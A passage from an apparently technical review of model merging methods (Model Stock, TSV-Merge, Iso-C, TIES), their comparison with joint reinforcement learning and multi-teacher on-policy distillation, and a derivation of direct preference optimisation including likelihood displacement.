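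They assumed that each task vector has a part that all the runs share and a random part perpendicular to it. The cosine of the angle θ between two task vectors then shows how much of their squared length is shared. Averaging two models halves the squared length of the random part but does not remove it, so the best estimate of the centre lies some way back towards the base:

W = t · W_average + (1 − t) · W_base, where t = 2cos θ / (1 + cos θ)

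The method calculates t separately for each layer and needs no tuning on held-out data. If the cosine is 0.5, t is 0.67 and the merge keeps most of the average.

The assumption fails for specialists in different tasks. With a cosine of 0.01, t is 0.02, and the merged model is almost the base model. The toy vectors have a cosine of about −0.5, so t is about −2, and the formula would move the weights away from both specialists, which makes no sense. Model Stock suits repeated runs on one task, but there is little reason to expect it to combine different skills.

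### TSV-Merge and Iso-C

The methods described so far treat a task vector as a long list of separate numbers. Subspace methods also use the matrix structure that most weights belong to. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the change to a matrix into simple patterns, each with an input direction, an output direction and a singular value that gives its strength. A few strong patterns often account for most of what fine-tuning did.

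TSV-Merge, which Crisostomi helped develop, is meant to stop tasks from using overlapping directions. To merge T models, it keeps the strongest 1/T of each task's patterns, so that together they fit into one matrix. It then replaces their directions with the nearest set of mutually perpendicular directions and rebuilds the matrix with the original strengths. In experiments with image models, keeping only 1/T of the patterns preserved 99 per cent of accuracy. Crisostomi found that dropping the weaker patterns and making the directions perpendicular produced a larger gain together than the sum of their separate gains.

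Iso-C addresses a different problem, in which tasks that change the weights in similar ways reinforce one another and crowd out the rest. *No Task Left Behind* (Marczak, Magistri and colleagues, 2025) merged CLIP models with task arithmetic and found that the merged model did well on the three digit and traffic-sign tasks but badly on textures, cars and scenes. Iso-C adds the task vectors, applies SVD to each matrix and replaces all the singular values with their mean. Singular values of 8, 2, 1 and 1 would all become 3. A direction that only one task uses then counts as much as one that several tasks share.

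*Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, by Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), criticises merging each matrix separately. In a model's attention layers, the query and key matrices affect the result only through their product. Suppose one model's query matrix is twice another's and its key matrix is half as large. The products are identical, but averaging gives 1.5 times the second model's query matrix and 0.75 times its key matrix, so the merged product is 12.5 per cent too large. Models with the same base start with the same matrices, so light fine-tuning probably causes only small errors of this kind. The paper's method merges the products layer by layer, and it beat strong earlier methods on several kinds of model. Unlike ordinary merging, it needs example inputs.

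### The overall scale and how to choose coefficients

The average of the two toy vectors has a length of 0.44, their sum 0.88 and the TIES result 1.02. The mathematics vector has a length of 0.95. So at λ = 1, TIES moves the toy model further than either specialist moved, and more than twice as far as averaging does. Comparing merging methods at one fixed λ may therefore largely measure how far each method moves the model.

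The difference between summing and averaging task vectors grows with the number of models. Twelve perpendicular task vectors of length 1 have a sum of length 3.5 and an average of length 0.29. Mergekit's normalisation setting turns the sum into an average by dividing it by the total of the coefficients. A published value of λ is of little use without knowing whether that setting was on.

People usually choose λ by trying several values on held-out questions, as with α in a blend, and Ilharco's team did this throughout. For people without such questions, Yadav and colleagues suggested keeping the top 20 per cent and setting λ to 1 for TIES. The usual fallback for task arithmetic was a λ of 0.4. With these defaults on a small CLIP model, TIES scored 72.4 and task arithmetic 60.4. When both were tuned on held-out data, they scored 73.6 and 70.1, so most of TIES's lead with the defaults came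 from a badly chosen λ for task arithmetic.

Each model can also have its own coefficient, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With eleven possible values for each of four models, there are 14,641 possible merges. Evolutionary search avoids trying them all. The program starts with random sets of coefficients, tests the merged models, keeps the best sets and creates new ones by combining and slightly altering those. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, by Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), credits Akiba and colleagues with using evolutionary search to optimise whole merging strategies. The search needs no gradients, but every candidate must be tested. It is also more likely than a short sweep to select a merge that scored well by chance.

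### A large test on public checkpoints

Most of these methods come from experiments in which each model had its own clearly defined task, but the checkpoints on Hugging Face are much more mixed. Hitit's team tested merging on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. For each, they collected 12 fine-tuned checkpoints that other people had published. The Llama 8B set included models for finance, Italian and Japanese, and one whose makers had removed its tendency to refuse requests.

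For every base model, the study merged 15 random sets each of two, four, six, eight and ten checkpoints, and also merged all twelve. It used the same sets for every method, and every merged model was tested on the same 16 benchmarks. The six methods were task arithmetic, TIES, Model Stock, TSV-Merge, Iso-C and Subspace Boosting, an add-on that raises the weaker singular values of a merge made by another method. Task arithmetic used λ = 1 with normalisation on, which made it equivalent to averaging the checkpoints. TIES kept the largest 10 per cent of each checkpoint's parameter changes and used λ = 0.1.

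The table gives the share of merges that beat the base model and the mean change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the four base models.

| Method | 2 checkpoints | 6 checkpoints | 12 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 49%, −0.02 | 100%, +0.74 | 100%, +1.02 |
| TIES | 78%, +0.11 | 87%, +0.18 | 75%, +0.13 |
| Model Stock | 53%, +0.02 | 82%, +0.09 | 100%, +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | 23%, −4.52 | 63%, −0.37 | 100%, +1.07 |
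| TIES with Subspace Boosting | 72%, +0.06 | 97%, +0.31 | 100%, +0.36 |
| TSV-Merge | 22%, −1.41 | 8%, −2.04 | 0%, −2.36 |
| Iso-C | 33%, −0.47 | 12%, −1.97 | 0%, −5.36 |

Only a quarter of the individual checkpoints beat their base, and on average they scored 1.11 points below it, but averaging six or more of them beat the base every time. The gain was small, though, and the percentages are based on fewer independent results than it may seem. There was only one merge of twelve checkpoints per base model, so 75 per cent means three out of four, and any two sets of ten drawn from the same twelve share at least eight checkpoints.

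An average over 16 benchmarks can also hide a large change in one of them. Merging all twelve Llama 3B checkpoints with Iso-C improved the result on PROST, a test of reasoning about physical objects, by 13 per cent but lowered the average by 2.5 points.

Hitit and colleagues also compared task arithmetic with the best single checkpoint for each base model. With twelve checkpoints, the merge was ahead by 0.82 points for Llama 3B, 1.72 for Qwen3 4B and 1.49 for Qwen3 8B. For Llama 8B, the merge was still 0.58 points behind the best checkpoint, which averaged 59.0, compared with 56.9 for the base model.

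This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the checkpoint used as the best was not the best. For Qwen3 4B it scored 54.5, below the base model's 55.3, yet the same study reports that a quarter of the checkpoints beat the base. The study's figures also show that 75 per cent of the Qwen3 4B checkpoints beat the supposed best one, as did 67 per cent for Qwen3 8B and 17 per cent for each Llama model. Merging's gains over the base model are unaffected. Merging did not beat the best available checkpoint for Llama 8B, and it remains unclear whether it did for the other three models.

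### Distance from the base and damage

Hitit's team measured how far each merged model's weights had moved from those of its base model. The distance was generally below 50 with task arithmetic, TIES and Model Stock. With TSV-Merge and Iso-C, it was often between 100 and 300 for the smaller models and above 300 for the 8-billion-parameter ones. The methods that moved the weights furthest also lost the most accuracy. The team concluded that large updates push a model out of the low-loss region around its base.

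They also varied λ while merging all twelve checkpoints. With normalisation, task arithmetic's accuracy was nearly constant from λ = 0.1 to 1.9 and dropped only at 10. Without normalisation, it fell quickly as λ rose. TIES lost accuracy steadily over the same range. Their explanation is that the task vectors were nearly perpendicular, so most of the changes cancelled when averaged. TIES removes values that disagree in sign, which leaves less to cancel.

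These sweeps are good evidence that too large an update does damage, but not that Iso-C is worse than task arithmetic at the same distance. Replacing singular values with their mean can't make an update longer. For example, singular values of 8, 2, 1 and 1 give a length of 8.4, while four values of 3 give 6. The greater distance must therefore have another cause, most likely that Iso-C started with the sum of the task vectors while task arithmetic used their average. Marczak and colleagues chose the scale for Iso-C on held-out data, whereas Hitit's team ran it at λ = 1 and reported no sweep for it or for TSV-Merge. A smaller coefficient might have prevented much of the 5.4-point loss.

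Hitit's team also tested the models without a chat template, although people would normally use them as assistants, and mostly on multiple-choice benchmarks. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether a merged model can hold a conversation, write working code or stop when its answer is finished. The benchmarks also didn't test most of what the checkpoints had been trained to do, such as speaking Japanese. A merge can score well on a general knowledge test by staying close to a good base model, even if it has lost the specialists' skills.

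Ren's team measured those skills directly and got a different ranking. They trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and document ranking, merged the specialists in pairs, and tested each merge on the tasks of its two parents. Plain averaging was the worst of the four methods. For the specialists trained by reinforcement learning, it gave a mean score of 60.1, against 66.2 for task arithmetic and 67.1 for TIES. Averaging two models halves each task vector, and half is often too little to keep the new skill. So averaging is a reasonable choice for a mixed collection of checkpoints, but TIES or a larger λ is worth trying for a few strong specialists.

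Mixing subjects did little harm in a smaller experiment by Hitit's team. They merged three mathematics and three medical checkpoints of Qwen3 8B, and with every method the merged model did about as well in each subject as a merge of only that subject's three checkpoints. With Qwen3 4B, this held for task arithmetic and TIES, but Iso-C and task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting showed larger gaps. These tests were also mostly multiple-choice, so they show that the merged models kept their knowledge of both subjects, which is easier than keeping the ability to write out a long solution.

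### What makes models mergeable

The simplest way to predict whether models will merge well is to check for a low cosine between their task vectors, but this is unreliable. Marczak's team found no clear correlation between a task's cosine with the merged update and how much the merge improved that task. Improvement did correlate, at 0.88, with how much of the task's change lay within the strongest directions of the merged update. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that two task vectors can be almost perpendicular overall and still overlap in the few directions that matter most. Nearly all the pairs in Hitit's study had cosines near zero, so cosine would have been little help in choosing between them.

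Two papers from January 2026 disagree about whether mergeability is a property of the individual model. *Will it Merge?* (2026) argues that it largely is. In its experiments, some updates survived merging regardless of what they were merged with, and a key predictor was the base model's prior knowledge of the task. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Mergeability* that success depends on the merging method and the partner model. They looked for properties of model pairs that predicted accuracy after merging, using five methods. On average, two methods shared only 64 per cent of their top five predictors. The most consistent predictor was alignment between the two models' gradients, the directions in which further training would move the weights.

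Both claims could be partly right. If the base model almost has a skill already, fine-tuning may need only a small change, which would be easier to preserve whichever other models are in the merge. Whether a larger change survives would depend more on those other models. This is a guess, but it suggests an easy precaution, which is to test a specialist merged with one other model before adding it to a merge of many.

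How well merging works also depends on how the models were fine-tuned. LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune a model on modest hardware, leaves the original matrices fixed and trains small additional ones. In *Family Matters* (2025), a study of adapting small models to Faroese, merges of models trained on related languages worked well after full fine-tuning, but after LoRA they were generally worse than the single-language models. The study cites earlier work with the same finding and suggests that LoRA-tuned models may be less well aligned internally. Its models were much smaller than most assistants, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

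The clearest recent evidence shows that specialists trained with reinforcement learning lose less when merged than those trained with SFT. Ren and colleagues trained SFT specialists on the same five tasks as the reinforcement-learning specialists already described. After merging with TIES, the mean score of the reinforcement-learning specialists fell by 7 per cent, from 72.2 to 67.1. The paper reports that the mean for the SFT specialists fell by 19 per cent, from 61.5 to 49.9, but the five separate SFT scores average 65.1, which makes the loss 23 per cent. Reinforcement learning also had the advantage with a 3-billion and a 24-billion-parameter base model and with two other training algorithms.

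Both merging methods were weakest on logic puzzles. The reinforcement-learning specialist scored 85.2 on its own, while the merged models scored 64.6 with TIES and 37.8 with plain averaging. Some skills evidently depend on nearly all of the changes that training made to the weights.

Ren's team give three reasons why reinforcement learning causes less conflict. One is that it uses on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the model being trained. The model was already fairly likely to produce these answers, so learning from them takes smaller changes to its weights. For mathematics, the length of the task vector was 6.50 after ordinary SFT, 2.36 after SFT on the model's own successful answers, and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. On-policy answers thus account for a good part of the reduction.

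Another reason is that the updates shrink as the model improves. Reinforcement learning scales each update by the advantage, which is the reward for an attempt minus the expected reward. Once nearly all attempts succeed, the advantages are close to zero and the weights hardly change. SFT doesn't scale down its updates this way, so it keeps moving the model towards its examples.

The third reason is that reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts. When the team removed the failures from the updates, the mean score on mathematics, code and instructions fell from 73.4 to 68.8, and merging did more damage.

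The size of the changes explains only part of the damage from merging. When Ren's team moved SFT specialists in a random direction, by the same distance as merging had moved them, performance barely changed, but moving them in the direction of the merge clearly harmed it. For two specialists, then, the damage comes mainly from the direction of the other model's changes, and distance from the base is at best a rough warning sign. A useful further test would be to lower the SFT learning rate until the changes are as small as those from reinforcement learning. If the gap between the two methods then mostly closed, people could make their specialists easier to merge without switching to reinforcement learning.

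## When to merge and when to train or distil instead

Someone who wants one model that is good at mathematics, code and tool use can train it on all three together. This joint training is usually reinforcement learning on a mixture of prompts, each with its own way of checking the answer. Alternatively, they can train a specialist for each subject from the same checkpoint and then combine the specialists, either by merging their weights or by distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the behaviour of others (the teachers).

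Joint training needs all the prompts and checking programs in one place, and changing one subject's recipe can mean retuning the whole run. Training separate specialists lets teams work in parallel, and a failed run affects only one specialist. People who download published specialists often can't train jointly because they don't have the data. Once the specialists exist, merging takes far less compute than any other way of combining them. Whether to merge then depends on how much skill is lost and how much training it takes to recover it.

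### How multi-teacher on-policy distillation works

The simplest way to distil is SFT: the specialists write answers and the student learns to imitate them. A possible weakness is that the student trains only on text that a teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes, and the errors can build up. On-policy distillation removes this mismatch by having the student write the answers. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe a version with several teachers:

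1. Start the student from the checkpoint that the specialists came from, and freeze the specialists.
2. Draw prompts from a mixture of subjects and have the student answer them.
3. Pass each answer to the specialist for that subject. The specialist writes nothing. It processes the student's answer and computes how probable it would have made each token.
4. Adjust the student's weights so that its token probabilities move towards the specialist's, then repeat with new answers.

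Training reduces the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, averaged over the tokens of the answer. In the simplest form, each token that the student wrote gets a score:

score = log p_teacher(token) − log p_student(token)

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is +0.47, and training makes the token more probable in that context. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the score is −1.61, and the token becomes less probable. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets 1,000 scores, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning typically gives one reward for the whole answer. In Ma's experiments, the student matched the instruction-following specialist after about 25,000 samples in that subject, while joint training needed 150,000 or more. But this comparison leaves out the roughly 175,000 samples used to train the specialist.

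A stronger teacher can make a student worse. When Ma's team replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model, the student's final score on AIME 2026 fell from 65.3 to 51.6, below its starting score of 54.5. The larger model's token probabilities were much further from the student's, so most of its scores discouraged certain outputs and few indicated what the student should do instead.

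Several developers of open models reported using this method in 2026. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and Duke University, lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 as examples. Xiaomi used it for MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, and the student beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks. Other developers, including StepFun for Step 3.5 Flash and Microsoft for MAI-Thinking-1, chose SFT on the specialists' answers.

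### Joint training compared with merging

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares the costs and results of all these approaches on one model, Qwen3-4B-Base after SFT on 14 million examples. Five copies each received 400 steps of reinforcement learning in one domain (mathematics, coding, science, instruction following or tool use), and a sixth received 1,000 steps on all five together. The table gives the mean score over nine benchmarks.

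| Model | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Shared start, after SFT | 48.0 |
| Plain average of the specialists | 53.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 60.2 |
| TIES | 61.0 |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 60.5 |
| On-policy distillation | 61.6 |
| Joint training | 61.2 |

Plain averaging is the only method that scores clearly below the rest. The other methods are within 1.5 points of one another, and five of the nine benchmarks used only one attempt per question, so the ranking of these methods is weak evidence of which is better.

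The methods differ more in compute. Training the five specialists took 15,779 GPU-hours and distilling them took another 1,452. Joint training took 10,051, or 58.3 per cent of that total. Merging needs no distillation, so joint training took 64 per cent of the GPU-hours needed to train the specialists for merging. This saving disappears if the specialists already exist, because merging them takes almost no compute and joint training still takes 10,051 GPU-hours.

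Part of the saving comes from running fewer steps, since five specialists at 400 steps each add up to 2,000. In a second comparison, each specialist had only 200 steps, and the merged model scored 57.0 against 61.2 for joint training. That comparison matched steps, not GPU-hours. If every step in a run took the same number of GPU-hours, the shorter specialist runs would have taken about 7,900 in total, so joint training still had the larger budget. Even so, its four-point lead suggests that the subjects helped one another more than they interfered. The mathematics specialist also outscored the science specialist, 58.5 to 53.8, on the hard science questions in GPQA-Diamond, which supports the same conclusion.

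Joint training seemed to make the model worse at judging its own reasoning. When asked whether its reasoning supported a correct answer, the jointly trained model scored 58.1, compared with 82.3 for a weight merge and 83.3 for the shared starting model. On instruction-following prompts it scored only 27.5. Some of this may be a formatting problem, because the test counted any reply without a readable verdict as a rejection and used only one wording of the request. Anyone who wants a model to check its own work should test for this before choosing joint training.

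### Why plain averaging falls behind

Plain averaging most likely did poorly because it shrinks the task vectors, as with Ren's pairs of specialists. With five specialists, each vector is reduced to a fifth of its length. On IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise and unusual instructions, the plain average scored 40.8, barely above the shared starting model's 38.4. The instruction-following specialist scored 59.5 and task arithmetic 61.6. TIES largely avoids this shrinking.

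Xie and colleagues isolated the effect of scale by sweeping the coefficients in task arithmetic, which differs from plain averaging only in scale when the coefficients are equal. They merged three Qwen3-8B specialists, for mathematics, instruction following and database queries. On validation questions, coefficients of one third recovered 54 per cent of the specialists' gains over the base model, and coefficients of 0.7 recovered 109 per cent, which means the merge beat the specialists.

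Coefficients can also be too large. With the mathematics coefficient at 1.6 and the other two still at 0.7, the mathematics score fell far below the base model's. Plain averaging was sometimes good enough, and on Ministral-3-3B, a small Mistral model, it recovered 102 per cent for the same three subjects. So a sweep should include coefficients that add up to more than 1, but it must test every skill at every setting.

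### The dispute over on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation performed clearly best in experiments by Ma and colleagues. They trained specialists from Qwen3-30B-A3B for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, and scaled the results so that 0 is the shared starting point and 1 is the specialists' level. Distillation scored 0.94, joint training 0.88, task arithmetic 0.86, SFT on the specialists' answers 0.82 and plain averaging 0.33.

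KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) also favours on-policy distillation, as a way to reduce the see-saw effect, in which merging improves one skill at the expense of another. But the report's headline results compare the finished coding agent with rival models. They are evidence that the whole recipe works, but they don't show whether a merge or SFT would have combined the same specialists just as well.

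Xie's team suspected that SFT had done badly in such comparisons because researchers had not tuned it properly. They used reinforcement learning to train two sets of specialists from four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. One set covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries. The other consisted of three agents, for household tasks in a text world, online shopping and database queries. They chose the learning rate separately for each method and ran SFT only on correct teacher answers.

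With these precautions, on-policy distillation's advantage over SFT disappeared. Averaged over the eight combinations of model and specialist set, SFT recovered 97.0 per cent of the specialists' gains and on-policy distillation 97.4 per cent. On Qwen3-8B, changing only the learning rate moved SFT's validation score by up to 11.3 points. Removing wrong answers raised SFT's recovery by 6.5 to 7 percentage points, but on-policy distillation's by no more than 1.6. An untuned SFT run on unfiltered answers can therefore make on-policy distillation look much better than it is.

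On-policy distillation also used far more GPU time than SFT. For Qwen3-8B, it took 383 GPU-hours on the first set of specialists and 416 on the second, compared with 26 and 18 for SFT, or 14.8 and 23.1 times as many. These ratios leave out the roughly 14 and 45 GPU-hours the teachers spent generating the answers for SFT. Including them lowers the ratios to about 10 and 7 if the answers are used for only one SFT run. Several runs can share the same answers, though, while on-policy distillation needs new ones from the student throughout training. Generating those answers took up most of its time, and the teachers' scoring took less than 3 per cent.

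The team also reran four published comparisons of on-policy distillation with SFT, from papers on the methods Open-MOPD, SKD, TCOD and ReOPD. The table shows on-policy distillation's lead over SFT, in points, as published and after the team tuned both methods and trained SFT on correct answers only.

| Comparison | Published lead | Lead in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | 6.6 | 2.8 |
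| TCOD | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| ReOPD | 6.0 | 0.1 |

The TCOD result shows how much a baseline can depend on training settings. The published SFT score was 28.8, but the team's first attempt, before any tuning, scored 65.7. They had trained the student on every action in an episode, whereas the software trains only on the last message by default. Much of the 34-point lead probably came from that setting.

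The reruns also have weaknesses. In three of the four, Xie's team chose settings on the same benchmarks they reported, and only Open-MOPD involved several specialists. The team did not rerun Ma's comparison, where most of distillation's lead over SFT comes from software engineering. Distillation solved 50.4 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SFT solved 45.8 per cent. The difference is 23 of 500 tasks, with one attempt at each, so chance may account for some of it. On-policy training may also really help with long software tasks, which Xie's team did not test. Still, their evidence is stronger for small models with specialists trained by reinforcement learning, and a claim that on-policy distillation is better needs a comparison with a well-tuned SFT run.

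### How well merging did in the same tests

Merging recovered about 99 per cent of the specialists' gains on Qwen3-8B, as much as either kind of distillation, but only 87 per cent on Qwen3-1.7B. Across the four models, it recovered an average of 96.6 per cent for the mixed set of specialists and 87.9 per cent for the three agents, whose skills overlap more. The worst result was 77.6 per cent, for the agents on Ministral-3-3B. The team had tried 64 merge configurations there, so a longer search would probably not have helped much.

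Joint training did best overall in this study, with an average recovery of 98.6 per cent. It also did the least harm to skills outside the training subjects, where scores fell by an average of 1.1 points, compared with 2.5 for on-policy distillation, 2.7 for merging and 3.6 for SFT.

Merging isn't possible when the teachers are larger than the student. Xie's team distilled the 8-billion-parameter agents into the 1.7-billion-parameter model. SFT recovered 99.3 per cent of the teachers' gains, compared with 73.3 per cent for on-policy distillation, but it lowered scores on other subjects by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for on-policy distillation.

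### Specialists that have moved far from their start

Reinforcement learning changes weights much less than SFT does, which makes specialists like Xie's fairly easy to combine. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used six specialists that had first been through large-scale SFT. Merging recovered 24 to 42 per cent of their gains, compared with 11 per cent for SFT on correct answers and 30 per cent for ordinary on-policy distillation. The specialists averaged only 3.6 points above the shared starting model, so a one-point difference in a method's score changes its percentage by about 28 percentage points. Still, none of the standard methods came close to matching the specialists.

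Liang's team think the trouble is that a teacher's scores are hard to learn from when teacher and student favour different next tokens. They measured the overlap between the 32 most probable tokens of each, which was 69 per cent for the general reasoning specialist. Making the student by averaging the weights of the shared starting model and all six specialists raised this to 75 per cent, and the overlap rose for the other five specialists too. Distillation starting from this merged model recovered 97.0 per cent. The recipe included several other changes, such as training on prompts that the specialist could solve and the student could not, so merging accounts for only part of the improvement.

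Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *No Pain, More Gain*, tested the starting point more directly with five specialists based on Qwen3-4B. Three were trained by SFT (medicine, law and tool use) and two by reinforcement learning (finance and instruction following). On-policy distillation starting from the shared checkpoint recovered 42.8 per cent of the specialists' gains. Starting from an equal average of the specialists raised this to 53.8 per cent, and starting with a short round of SFT raised it to 59.0 per cent. The equal average did little for tool use, where the student completed 11 per cent of tasks and the specialist 67 per cent.

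To remedy this, they kept merging during distillation. Every 25 steps they tested the student, and for each subject with a recovery of 60 per cent or less they added 0.3 times that specialist's task vector. Recovery rose to 86.9 per cent. By the end, the coefficients had added up to 1.1 for tool use and 0.2 for finance, whereas an equal average gives every specialist the same coefficient. Adding the same amounts before distillation gave 79.0 per cent, so most of the benefit came from starting with a larger and better-balanced merge. Adding them all after distillation gave 23.3 per cent, which was worse than not merging.

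The student with the best score before distillation did not always finish best. On tool use, a student given a short round of SFT started ahead of one merged with larger coefficients but finished behind it. To find out why, Kim and colleagues had the specialists complete answers that the students had begun. The specialists did better when merged students had begun the answers, even where those students were no better on their own. A teacher that can successfully continue a student's text probably also evaluates its tokens better. Because benchmark scores alone can mislead, comparing starting points requires a short trial of distillation from each.

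Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *P2-MOPD*, made the merge coefficients trainable, so distillation adjusts them together with the student's weights. They followed Kim's set-up without tool use. At 4 billion parameters, distillation recovered 46.8 per cent starting from the shared checkpoint and 83.1 per cent starting from an equal average, and trainable coefficients raised this to 94.9 per cent. The last improvement came mainly from medicine, whose coefficient rose from 0.25 to 0.63. Ordinary distillation had barely moved the weights in the medical specialist's direction. Training with trainable coefficients took 24 per cent longer for the same number of steps, but the student passed ordinary distillation's final score within half of those steps.

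The results from Kim's and Wang's teams are good evidence about where on-policy distillation should start. They are much weaker evidence that distillation was necessary, because neither team compared its method with a full, tuned SFT run on correct answers.

### A rule for choosing

If no specialists exist yet and one team has the prompts and checking programs for every subject, joint training is the best first choice. It costs less than training specialists separately and preserved other skills better in Xie's tests. Separate specialists make more sense if different teams have to work independently, or if the joint model turns out bad at checking its own reasoning.

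If specialist models that share a base already exist, merging them is the first thing to try, with a sweep of the merging coefficients that includes totals above 1. Merging is most likely to be enough when the specialists were trained with reinforcement learning, cover different subjects and have around 8 billion parameters or more. The merged model should pass a separate test for each skill.

If the merge loses too much, and there are prompts with answers that a program can check, the next step is SFT on the specialists' correct answers at several learning rates. On-policy distillation is justified if SFT still leaves a gap or damages other skills. If the specialists themselves had long SFT, it is reasonable to go straight from the merge to on-policy distillation, with the merged model as the student. In either case, the teachers should share the student's base model. If the only good teacher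 is a larger model, SFT on its correct answers is the better way to gain the skill, provided tests on other subjects show an acceptable loss.

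## How direct preference optimisation works

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the DPO loss from the same objective as RLHF. Under the right assumptions the two methods should therefore produce the same model, though in practice they often produce different ones.

### From the goal to the loss

In symbols, the RLHF objective for a model π with reference model π_ref is:

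maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that π generates and r is the reward for y. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

For any reward function, one can write down the best possible model:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

This multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the goal gives β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), averaged over prompts. Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models agree, so the maximum is at π = π*.

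Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 0.2 and 0. With β = 0.1, the better answer's factor is exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4, and its new probability is 7.4 / (7.4 + 1), or about 0.88. With β = 1, that probability is about 0.55.

For a real model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which no computer can work out. RLHF avoids the sum by approaching π* gradually through reinforcement learning. DPO instead uses the formula solved for the reward:

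r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) cancels. Write Δ for the log-ratio, which is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. Then

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(β · (Δ_chosen − Δ_rejected))

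and the loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ(β · (Δ_chosen − Δ_rejected))

To calculate the loss, a program runs both answers through the model and its frozen reference copy and adds up each answer's token log-probabilities, so the model doesn't generate any text during training.

### A worked example and the meaning of β

At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so both values of Δ are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose β = 0.1 and an update raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected one's by 1. The margin Δ_chosen − Δ_rejected is then 3, and the loss drops to −log σ(0.3), or 0.554.

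Suppose instead that the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by 4 and that of the rejected answer falls by 11. The margin is 7 and the loss drops further, to 0.403, although the chosen answer is now about a fiftieth as likely as before.

The size of each training step is proportional to β · σ(−β · margin). The σ term is 0.5 at the start and 0.33 at a margin of 7, and it approaches 1 for pairs the model strongly ranks in the wrong order. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

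A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model. For a predicted 90 per cent chance that the chosen answer wins, the margin must be 22 at β = 0.1 and 220 at β = 0.01. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for the DPO part of TRL, describes β as the strength of the preference signal, which is easy to misread as meaning that a larger β changes the model more. β does multiply the gradient, but Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales gradients and largely cancels this effect.

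DPO can do a lot of damage to a model. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) tuned a speech model that generates audio tokens much as a language model generates text. Its word error rate was 3.9 per cent before tuning, 4.6 per cent after DPO with β = 0.1, and 29.8 per cent after DPO with β = 0.01.

RLHF applies the KL penalty to newly generated answers throughout training, and some teams adjust β as they go. Lambert notes that in DPO, the dataset and β determine before training begins how far the ideal solution is from the reference model.

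### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with one reward for each complete answer. It also assumes that the search covers every possible distribution over answers, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) states. A real network can represent only some of these distributions, and changing the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

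The preference pairs must cover the answers that matter, because the loss is computed only on answers in the pairs. It helps if the reference model generated these answers. When another model had generated them, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned their own model on the chosen answers and used the result as the reference model.

Wrong labels are a particular problem because DPO puts most weight on pairs that the model seems to rank wrongly. If β times the margin is 2, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.12, but the same pair with its labels swapped has a weight of 0.88. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *PORT* that even a correct label is crude, since a rejected answer can contain sound reasoning steps and a chosen one can contain errors. Their method gives suspicious tokens less weight.

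### Likelihood displacement

The second update in the worked example is a case of likelihood displacement, in which training reduces the loss but makes the chosen answers less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and showed that the lost probability can go to answers with the opposite meaning.

In one experiment, researchers trained models to give one-token answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", became more likely to answer "No", "Never" or "Maybe".

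The loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, so it is equally sensitive to both. The imbalance behind displacement must therefore come from the network, where one change to the weights affects many answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) is wrong to attribute displacement to the loss being more sensitive to the rejected answer's log-probability.

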